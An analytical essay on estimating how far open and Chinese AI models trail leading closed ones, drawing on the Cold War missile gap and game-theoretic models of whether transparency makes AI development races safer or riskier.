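Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis, the AI Security Institute and CAISI have all published estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a newer estimate for cybersecurity alone in *The Epoch Brief*. Another group of researchers compared results on 17 benchmarks, separating benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

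| Source | What it compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models on its index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time that open models took to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| AI Security Institute | Open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed models on cybersecurity benchmarks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
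| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 8 benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | A DeepSeek model and American models, on tests CAISI chose in advance | 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six. The average difference in the same data was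 8 points, which would be about seven months at 14 points a year.

Whether the questions are public or private makes an even bigger difference. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, researchers set thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The gaps were nearly twice as long on private questions as on public ones.

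The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. But testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The researchers also had to judge which comparisons were fair, because few benchmarks had been run on every important model.

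CAISI's eight-month figure is close to the result from private questions. In its tests on ARC Prize's second benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. ARC Prize had measured the two American models at about 69% and 85%. CAISI's set-up therefore seems to have lowered the American models' scores, and may have lowered DeepSeek's too. Comparing DeepSeek's 46% with ARC Prize's 85% for GPT-5.5 would exaggerate the gap.

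Even when a gap in benchmark scores is accurate, the higher-scoring model may be less useful for work. Cloutier and colleagues thought Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

Comparisons between the two countries vary just as much. SPAR found an American lead of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gave the United States 68.1 out of 100 and China 59.4, but the technical performance of AI systems made up only 15% of the index. Policy and governance made up another 10%, and the United States scored 3.6 points higher there. Without that category, the American lead would shrink from 8.7 points to 5.1. The index may give a broad picture of a country's AI industry, but it is nearly useless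 for finding out who has the better models.

### Why a gap can close on one measure and widen on another

Two observers can also agree about how good the models are and still disagree about whether the gap is closing. Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any of the task's many steps wrong. The leading model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and the trailing model on 0.4%. Some time later, the rates have fallen to 0.01% and 0.04%. One observer may conclude that the gap has narrowed, because the difference fell from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points, while the other concludes that it hasn't, because the trailing model still makes four times as many mistakes.

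| Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-step task, at first | 90.5% | 67.0% | 23.5 points |
| Success on a 100-step task, later | 99.0% | 96.1% | 2.9 points |
| Length of task done half the time, at first | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |
| Length of task done half the time, later | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps | 5,198 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up on success rate, but the leader is further ahead than ever on task length. If both models improved at the same steady pace, the follower is still as many months behind as it was at the start.

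Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when each pattern occurs. They compared a leader whose spending on computing grows exponentially with a follower whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both, so each one's effective computing power grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both models approach the limit.

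On a measure without a maximum, the gap normally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. If the follower's computing power grows as *a*^*t* and the leader's as *b*^*t*, where *t* is time and *b* is larger than *a*, the logarithms are *t* log *a* and *t* log *b*, which keep moving apart. The logarithms of those two numbers differ by log(log *b* / log *a*), which doesn't change with time. The gap therefore stays constant on a measure that grows like this double logarithm and never closes on one that grows faster, and task length grows much faster.

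The result applies to the long run, since on a measure with a maximum the gap first widens and then narrows, which could take many years. It also assumes that the follower keeps benefiting from at least some of the industry's progress in algorithms. Still, it explains how the same trend could show the American lead over China growing on one graph and shrinking on another, with both graphs correct.

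Two measures of the same models can give different results. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost level on OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 is about 28 points ahead. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and later stages of training, which log-perplexity doesn't measure.

The right measure depends on what the observer is worried about. A government that wants to know who will first automate months of research should look at task length, but one that fears a particular attack should check whether the trailing models can already carry it out. In an offline test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That danger doesn't depend on how many months GLM trails the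 best closed model.

### Judging a firm by its resources

Observers who can't test a firm's internal models often look at what the firm is building, buying and earning. Data centres are the easiest to see, because a large one covers many acres and needs a lot of cooling equipment. Analysts count the cooling units in satellite pictures to estimate how much power the site can use. These estimates can show that a firm has overstated its capacity. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was running at a gigawatt, but Epoch AI's analysts estimated from satellite pictures that it had enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

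Satellite pictures of data centres don't show whether the chips inside are in use. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had built hundreds of AI data centres and that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. An observer who counted the buildings would have greatly overestimated how much computing Chinese AI firms were using.

Chip sales and trade records show where the hardware went. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. But official figures can miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had taken $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese firms can also legally rent chips in other countries, and that computing power would not appear in Chinese import records.

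Spending and hiring show what a firm is trying to do, but they don't prove that it has a strong model. In January 2025 Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure, and in April it released the disappointing Llama 4. It then tried to catch up by hiring leading researchers from its rivals, some on pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Within weeks, at least two of the hires had returned to OpenAI. Meta had no strong model in 2025 despite the spending and hiring.

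Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index when the best model was at 157.9, which put Meta about three months behind. Money and people evidently helped, but the results took about a year to show, so these signals were useful but early.

Revenue is better evidence that customers find a firm's products useful, though the common figures can mislead. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues credited Anthropic with more than $65 billion of annual recurring revenue. Firms usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. Both figures can be right for a firm that is growing quickly, but a reader who mistook the first for a year's revenue would be far off.

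Revenue also doesn't track the rankings. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Anthropic seldom competed for the top of the leaderboards while OpenAI and Google were trading places there in 2025. Anthropic was turning Claude into a popular programming tool, which brought in most of its later growth.

Of these signals, only leaks can reveal an internal model directly, but they usually reveal only part of a firm's work. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement than earlier generations had been. The report seems to have been accurate, since OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later to a muted reception. Many readers concluded from the report that AI progress in general was stalling, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which used a different method and scored far higher than earlier models on several hard tests.

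### What DeepSeek's training cost showed

The most expensive misreading of a signal so far concerned the cost of a Chinese model. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company until then.

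When DeepSeek reported the $5.6 million figure, it stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips. Buying the 2,048 chips it used would have cost about $60 million, at roughly $30,000 each. Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million to be the full cost of catching up with the American labs. Some concluded that those labs were wasting their money, and others that export controls on chips had failed.

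On 31 January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers over the years. DeepSeek never confirmed this, and the fund used some of those chips for other purposes, so the figure can't simply replace the $5.6 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Headlines reported this as the cost of R1, although it excluded the cost of V3.

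Dario Amodei wrote at the time that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at about the cost to be expected as training got cheaper. He was also arguing for tighter export controls on China, so he had a reason to play down a Chinese competitor's achievement. His comparison is still fairer than comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with an American firm's entire budget.

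Investors could have checked DeepSeek's capability that same week, since anyone could download R1 and test it. Cloutier and colleagues later found it 12.1 points behind OpenAI's early reasoning models on their set of benchmarks. The gap between open and closed models had been 35.8 points at the start of the previous period. DeepSeek closed the 12.1-point gap with an update in May. R1 was a real advance, but nobody outside DeepSeek could measure the cost figure that moved the market.

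### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American officials made a much larger mistake about who was ahead in 1957. That August the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The first two flights of the American equivalent, Atlas, had ended in explosions. In November the Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States could be badly exposed by about 1960, and newspapers soon obtained its findings.

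The Soviet Union clearly had a working missile, but nobody in Washington knew how many it was building. American U-2 spy planes made only about two dozen flights over Soviet territory in four years and photographed a fraction of it. Analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the government made missiles a priority. Others then treated these estimates as forecasts of actual production.

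| Date | Source | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | National Intelligence Estimate | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1958 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,000 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | US Air Force | 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Central Intelligence Agency | 150 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 by mid-1961 |
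| June 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate, after new satellite pictures | 10 to 25 |
| After the Cold War | Historians using Soviet records | About 4 in 1961 |

The three estimates from August 1960 follow the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range land-based missiles and wanted more of them, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because honest analysts can easily settle on the assumptions that suit their employer when the evidence is thin.

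Politicians also gained from warning of a Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, predicted in 1959 that the Soviets would have 3,000 missiles within a few years. Some of his information came from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a missile gap in 1958 and campaigned on the issue in 1960.

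The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev may have gained the most. He boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, which made him look strong in his dispute with the West over Berlin without having to pay for the missiles. American politicians who repeated the alarming estimates made his threats more believable.

Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because the U-2 pictures had not shown any missiles in service beyond the test site. But he couldn't publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. The pictures were also inconclusive because the planes had missed much of the Soviet Union, and the missiles might have been there. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and the flights over their territory ended.

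That August an American satellite from a secret programme called Corona dropped a capsule of film, and a plane caught it in mid-air. This one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were blurry, but the Soviet missile was so big that it needed a huge launch site supplied by rail, so analysts knew where to look. By September 1961, after several more missions, they had covered most of the likely places and found very few sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that the missile force was small.

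The Soviets had decided that their first missile was too clumsy and expensive to deploy in large numbers. By then the United States had several dozen Atlas missiles and a growing number of missiles on submarines, so the gap was actually in its favour.

Satellites could settle this question for missiles because a launcher is part of the weapon, and analysts who had searched the railways could be confident that few launchers existed. A data centre is only one of the things a firm needs to make a good model. Analysts who correctly counted every data centre would know how much computing each firm could do, but would still have to guess what it had trained and how well the training had gone.

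The public learned the truth about the missiles later than the government did. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters in a private briefing that there was no missile gap, and the White House contradicted him. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described the American advantage in a public speech that October. He offered no satellite pictures as evidence, and the government did not declassify the photographs from the Corona satellites until 1995.

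## Would rivals take fewer risks if they knew where they stood?

Better information might have slowed the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, since the United States was racing against Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. But information can also speed up a race. President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite until Sputnik showed him how close the Soviets were. He then gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project.

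Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use both episodes to illustrate a mathematical model of when knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer or more dangerous. The danger they study is an accident caused by someone skimping on safety to go faster.

### How the model works

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a new biological weapon. Each has a capability *x*, which depends on things like its wealth and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner builds the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for both sides.

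The better performer usually wins. A state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. This is the same S-shaped curve that Chatbot Arena uses to rank chatbots. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss regardless of performance, and as *m* grows, even a small lead becomes almost certain to win.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the *enmity* between them. When η is 1, a state thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when η is near 0, it hardly cares who wins. If a state wins with probability *P*, its expected payoff is therefore *P* times its own safety level, plus (1 − *P*)(1 − η) times its rival's.

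Suppose one state's capability is 0.05 higher than its rival's, both have chosen a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.9. The leader is considering cutting its safety level to 0.8.

| | Decisive race (*m* = 10) | Less decisive race (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning at safety 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Leader's chance of winning at safety 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Leader's expected payoff at safety 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
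| Leader's expected payoff at safety 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The leader benefits from cutting safety only in the decisive race. In that race, the cut lowers the other state's chance of winning from 38% to 18%, so the other state would do better to cut its own safety to 0.8 as well. The leader's chance then returns to 62%, but the risk of disaster has doubled from 10% to 20%, and both states are worse off than before either cut. The leader also has a reason to cut again.

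### What changes when states know more

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations. If no state knows any state's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. If each state knows only its own, strong states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, and weak states take more risks. If all capabilities are public, each state's choice depends on the gap between them.

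Rivals turn out to be at least as safe when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, as when each knows only its own. But governments and firms can't forget what they know about themselves, so the practical question is whether they should learn about each other.

Revealing capabilities has opposite effects depending on how far apart rivals are. If they find a wide gap, they compete less, because the leader can be careful and still be likely to win, while the laggard would gain little by being reckless. If they find they are close, they cut safety, because a little extra speed changes the odds most when the two sides perform equally well. When they are equal, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points if *m* is 10, but by only 0.25 points if *m* is 1.

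On balance, rivals take fewer risks when they know where they stand, unless small leads decide the race. In simulations with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when small leads mattered less (*m* below about 6) and more dangerous when they mattered more.

### The older and gloomier model

A decade earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. In their model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI, the best performer always wins, which is the same as making *m* infinite.

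In that model, the leader limits its safety level to keep the laggard from overtaking. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the laggard can draw level by setting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Going slightly lower wins it the race and a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − η)*s*, where η is enmity. The laggard does at least as well by staying behind if *s* is no more than Δ/η, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety and a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5. A lead of 0.05 allows only 0.06, which makes a disaster almost certain.

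Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk. For two teams, these produce the following figures.

| Enmity | Maximum capability µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know only their own capability | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 49% |

With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 0.8, public information is safer than private information even here. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the text but not in their abstract. Their formulas also show that public and private information are almost equally risky, at about 49%, with the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated. So at those values, public information does extra harm in quite decisive races, but almost none when the best performer is certain to win.

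As µ grows, the risk falls faster when each team knows only its own capability than when capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, and doubling µ cuts the chance that both are weak to roughly a quarter. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks if the teams are close in capability, and doubling µ cuts the chance of that only to about half.

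### How decisive is the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging *m* by how sure people are that investment will bring progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. They then invested heavily and later tested one, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it could ignite the atmosphere.

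Their other cases are weaker evidence. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try to catch up. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations. Several also concern how fast a state built something, not how much safety it gave up.

The evidence on decisiveness in AI is mixed. The top spot on Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks, and a firm that loses it can usually recover, which suggests a low *m*. But developers are confident that more computing power will produce better models, which suggests a high *m*. A small lead might also grow by itself if AI systems start doing much of the research. Firms will act on whichever of these they believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more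 dangerous if the hype is wrong.

### When rivals find out late

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can agree to slow down, watch whether the other does, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which firms can do this.

Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can support, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by *pacing*, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Each firm is tempted to race because its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

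In one version, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models. A firm that breaks the pact can therefore race unnoticed until then, and it keeps the lead it builds before its rival starts racing too. The longer the delay before deployment, the more tempting it is to break the pact.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much the delay matters. A racing firm adds one unit of capability a year, which raises its own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Safety research can support half a unit a year, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the risk is the same however far capability gets ahead of safety. From these assumptions, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay at which a pact can survive.

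| Yearly risk of disaster once firms outrun safety | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, even with no delay |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 to 11 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Recent release lags seem to run from one to seven months, and in the 5.5% case a seven-month lag would be enough to break a pact. Fudenberg and Koh mention that firms could shorten the lag by letting embedded evaluators report on unreleased models. This would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. If one firm expects the other to race, it does best to race too.

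Pacing is also easier when the danger to the firms' own profits is greater, because these firms care about nothing else. If a disaster would mostly hurt other people, the firms may race even if they can see each other clearly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can quit a race but not re-enter it. A firm learns that its rival has quit only after a delay. If the delay is short, the firm that stays in gains very little from holding out, so fast monitoring limits how far the race goes.

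### What players did in an experiment

People may not behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a racing game in pairs. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. Winners could then lose everything they had earned, with a probability that depended on how often they had played Unsafe. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the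 version of the game.

Neither of the two predictions the researchers registered in advance came true. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who had been cautious in a separate gambling task weren't reliably more cautious in the race. The regressions suggest that players took slightly more risks in the 10% version, which was added later, than in the others, although one caption in the paper says the opposite.

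The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. In the fullest version of that analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played it. In a second analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and stopped being significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front more likely to play Unsafe again. A title saying that players tended to copy a reckless opponent would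 have been better supported.

All the players could see their opponent's moves, winnings and progress, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more careful with less information. A follow-up could hide the opponent's progress from half of the pairs. It would probably need human players, because leading language models that played the same game used more extreme and less varied strategies than people did (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

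### More than two players

The AI race has more than two competitors. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, when every team's capability is public, the leader takes more risk the closer the second-best team is, and the gap between them tends to shrink as more teams join. If µ and enmity are both 1, the risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Publishing everyone's position in a crowded race could therefore be worse than the two-team results suggest. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if µ is high, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

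### More than one prize

A race may also have several winners. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which people play governments and technology companies. Teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at about the same time. This evidence is hard to weigh, because it comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the rules shaped what the players could do. But AI firms in 2026 do seem to be sharing a market.

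Sharing the prize reduces the temptation to cut safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the older model a promise by every firm to donate part of its winnings to good causes. If firms promise half and think a donation is 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as enmity of about 0.56. A leader ahead by 0.45 can then raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.8, so public information does less harm.

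However, when a race has several winners, each of them can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's safety also mattered, and the risk went up. Each side benefits less from its own caution, and the loser tends to be more reckless.

### Information that may not be honest

The models assume that whatever rivals learn about each other is true. But a laggard gains from sounding strong when nobody can check, and Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles were false. Deception was also common in the tabletop games, even after players had agreed to slow down, and theft of AI models or trade secrets was one of the most frequent events. Stolen information might be more accurate than a press release, but theft can also help a laggard catch up, which may lead both rivals to take more risks, because close rivals take the biggest ones.

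Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their model is limited because real states choose what to disclose and whether to spy. When firms can't prove their claims, a firm's silence no longer reveals that it is weak. A rival that hears a boast has to guess whether it is close behind or far behind, and so whether to relax.

Accurate information about a rival's capabilities doesn't reveal how the rival intends to use them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and knows whether it would use that advantage to dominate another state. The other state doesn't know, and may attack first out of fear. Telling it exactly how strong the leader is would not remove the fear and could make it worse.

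These results suggest that firms should be careful about what they let evaluators tell their rivals. A pact to pace development needs quick warning of a breach, but it doesn't require firms to keep track of who is ahead, and in the other models that knowledge alarms close rivals. An embedded evaluator could report only whether a firm has stayed below an agreed limit on capability, without saying by how much. The evaluator would still have to measure capability well enough to notice a breach, and the rival would have to believe the report.
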